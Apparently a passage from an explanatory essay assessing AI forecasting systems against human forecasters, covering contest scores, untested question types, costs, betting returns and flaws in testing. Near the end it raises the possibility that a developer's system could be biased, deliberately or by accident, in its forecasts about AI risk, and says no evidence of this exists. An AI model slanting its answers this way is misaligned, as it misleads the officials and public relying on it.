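The Metaculus Cup avoids several of these problems, because people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same months and can update their forecasts. Metaculus users had given an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer 2026 Cup. On 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning system. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

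A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a good deal. Preseen came third in the spring Cup and was around fortieth midway through the summer one. The human entrants may not have been the best forecasters in the world. The Cup also rewarded entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a system that can check every question every day.

Metaculus's FutureEval contest gives a fairer comparison of judgement, because it scores both sides at a single moment. It matches a team of ten Pro Forecasters against the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the AI team did worse.

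| Period | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These points are based on the logarithmic score. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 20 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2 times as high as the AI team did. The summer gap is negligible and could easily be due to chance. The spring result was also uncertain, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a range from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to an AI lead of 2.4.

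The Pros still took the top four places in the individual summer ranking, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The AI team nearly tied the Pros because it included only the best systems, whereas a team of all 274 trailed the Pros by 12 points. The claim that AI forecasts as well as people is therefore true of a few AI systems compared with a few people. The human forecasters can also use AI for their research, so the contest partly compares AI alone with people using AI.

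Together, the Cup and FutureEval are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had always won by a large margin. The two 2026 contests have made that point out of date, though they don't show that AI is ahead.

Alexander quotes a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. The results so far are consistent with that prediction, but also with AI forecasting improving steadily and soon passing the human level.

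### Questions the scores don't reach

AI systems may be weaker at the conditional forecasts that officials often need. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the institute's experts thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. ForecastBench's human comparison can't be used to check this, because Karger and colleagues left combined questions out of the set that people answered.

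Causal questions are harder still, because a correct conditional forecast can make monitors look harmful if governments mostly send them to tense countries, as in the ceasefire example. An AI forecaster could avoid this by forecasting separately for calm and tense countries and weighting each forecast by how likely that condition is. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 forecasts for a choice between two policies. At $8 each, these would cost about $16,000, though sharing research between forecasts should make them much cheaper. The method would still fail if the developers left out an important condition.

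The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see its effect directly. A good result would be encouraging, but events in the real world have many more causes than events in the game.

AI forecasting over long horizons is also largely untested. A Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British start-up Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to test this properly. Some of ForecastBench's questions have ten-year horizons, but the earliest of those won't resolve until 2034.

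The scored questions can differ from an official's in other ways too. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled. Good Judgment found that AI wrote questions that were ambiguous or relied on data that didn't exist. An official with only a vague worry would still need help turning it into a good question.

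### What becomes easier to accept

AI forecasting makes cost and delay much smaller obstacles. Hindustan Times reports that one forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000, enough for 1,250 AI forecasts at $8 each. The official with the ceasefire problem could compare many versions of the mission, ask what would change each forecast, and repeat the questions every week. This partly answers the complaint that one probability doesn't tell anyone what to do.

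AI forecasters also write out their reasons, which officials and journalists have long wanted. Readers can check the sources and the argument, but these may not fully explain how the system reached its forecast. If a system runs a question five times, takes the median and then recalibrates it with Platt scaling, the final probability may be one that none of the five explanations supports.

Alexander expects people to accept an 11% chance of something more readily from a machine than from a person, partly because they are used to AI speaking that way in science fiction. He also thinks a well-known product would be easier to cite than a panel of unknown people. These are guesses, and he himself doubted the AI forecasts on a question that mattered to his movement. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and Preseen's gave 2.2%.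 His movement had put money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, but he admitted that it was "a bad look".

There is still little evidence of AI forecasts being used. Start-ups sell them to hedge funds and governments, according to Hindustan Times, which doesn't name the clients or describe any decision that a forecast changed. Riviere treats Mantic's system as another professional forecaster whose opinion can improve his own. Good Judgment uses AI to draft questions and reports but keeps people involved in all its client work.

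The best-documented use of AI forecasting is betting. FutureSearch increased a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi by 6% between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. People hear about returns like this but not about the traders whose systems lost money, so it is weak evidence of what a typical client would earn. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat it because his system had already made the easy profits.

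### New reasons for doubt

AI forecasters may agree because they share the same mistake. FutureSearch's 7% and Preseen's 8.8% may not be independent estimates, since both companies may rely on similar models that learned from much the same text. If the errors of ten equally good systems have a correlation of 0.8, averaging all ten reduces the error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent systems would. With a correlation of 0.2, the ten are equivalent to about 3.6 independent systems. Some developers deliberately add a model whose errors differ from the others'. Prediction markets may also soon stop providing an independent check if most of the serious traders start using the same few models.

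Tests on past events create another problem. Start-ups like them because a system can answer the same question repeatedly with different instructions, whereas a human would remember the answer. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, or may find it in a web page updated later. Asking the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment in which this left a 52% gap in Brier scores.

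Flaws in testing weaken some earlier claims that AI systems match human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111 (lower is better), but the test used questions that had already resolved. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices rather than superforecasters. Another team claimed that its AI beat a human crowd, scoring 0.0934 against 0.0952, but it had applied Platt scaling to the AI's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without that adjustment, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

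An AI system's track record can also go out of date. A model's knowledge becomes stale if the developer keeps using it, but after a replacement, part of the published record comes from a different model. New models are usually better, so the old record may understate the system's accuracy, but clients can't rule out that a new version is worse at one kind of question.

These doubts are most serious when the subject is AI itself. Google DeepMind and xAI have both entered systems in ForecastBench, and both have a large stake in what people believe about the dangers of AI. A developer could bias its system's answers deliberately or by accident. No evidence of such a bias has emerged, but a system could score well on elections and oil prices and still be biased about AI.

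AI forecasters, like people, have also underestimated how fast AI improves. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, and it lists this among their failures. The Millennium Problems are a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The institute's experts say that telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system then raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow.

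A government that wanted an AI forecast of AI risk could ask systems from competing developers and compare their forecasts with those of people who hadn't seen them. It could also score the systems and the people on questions about AI whose answers will be known within a year. The scores would reveal whether a system keeps underestimating AI progress, but not whether it misjudges the risk of extinction.
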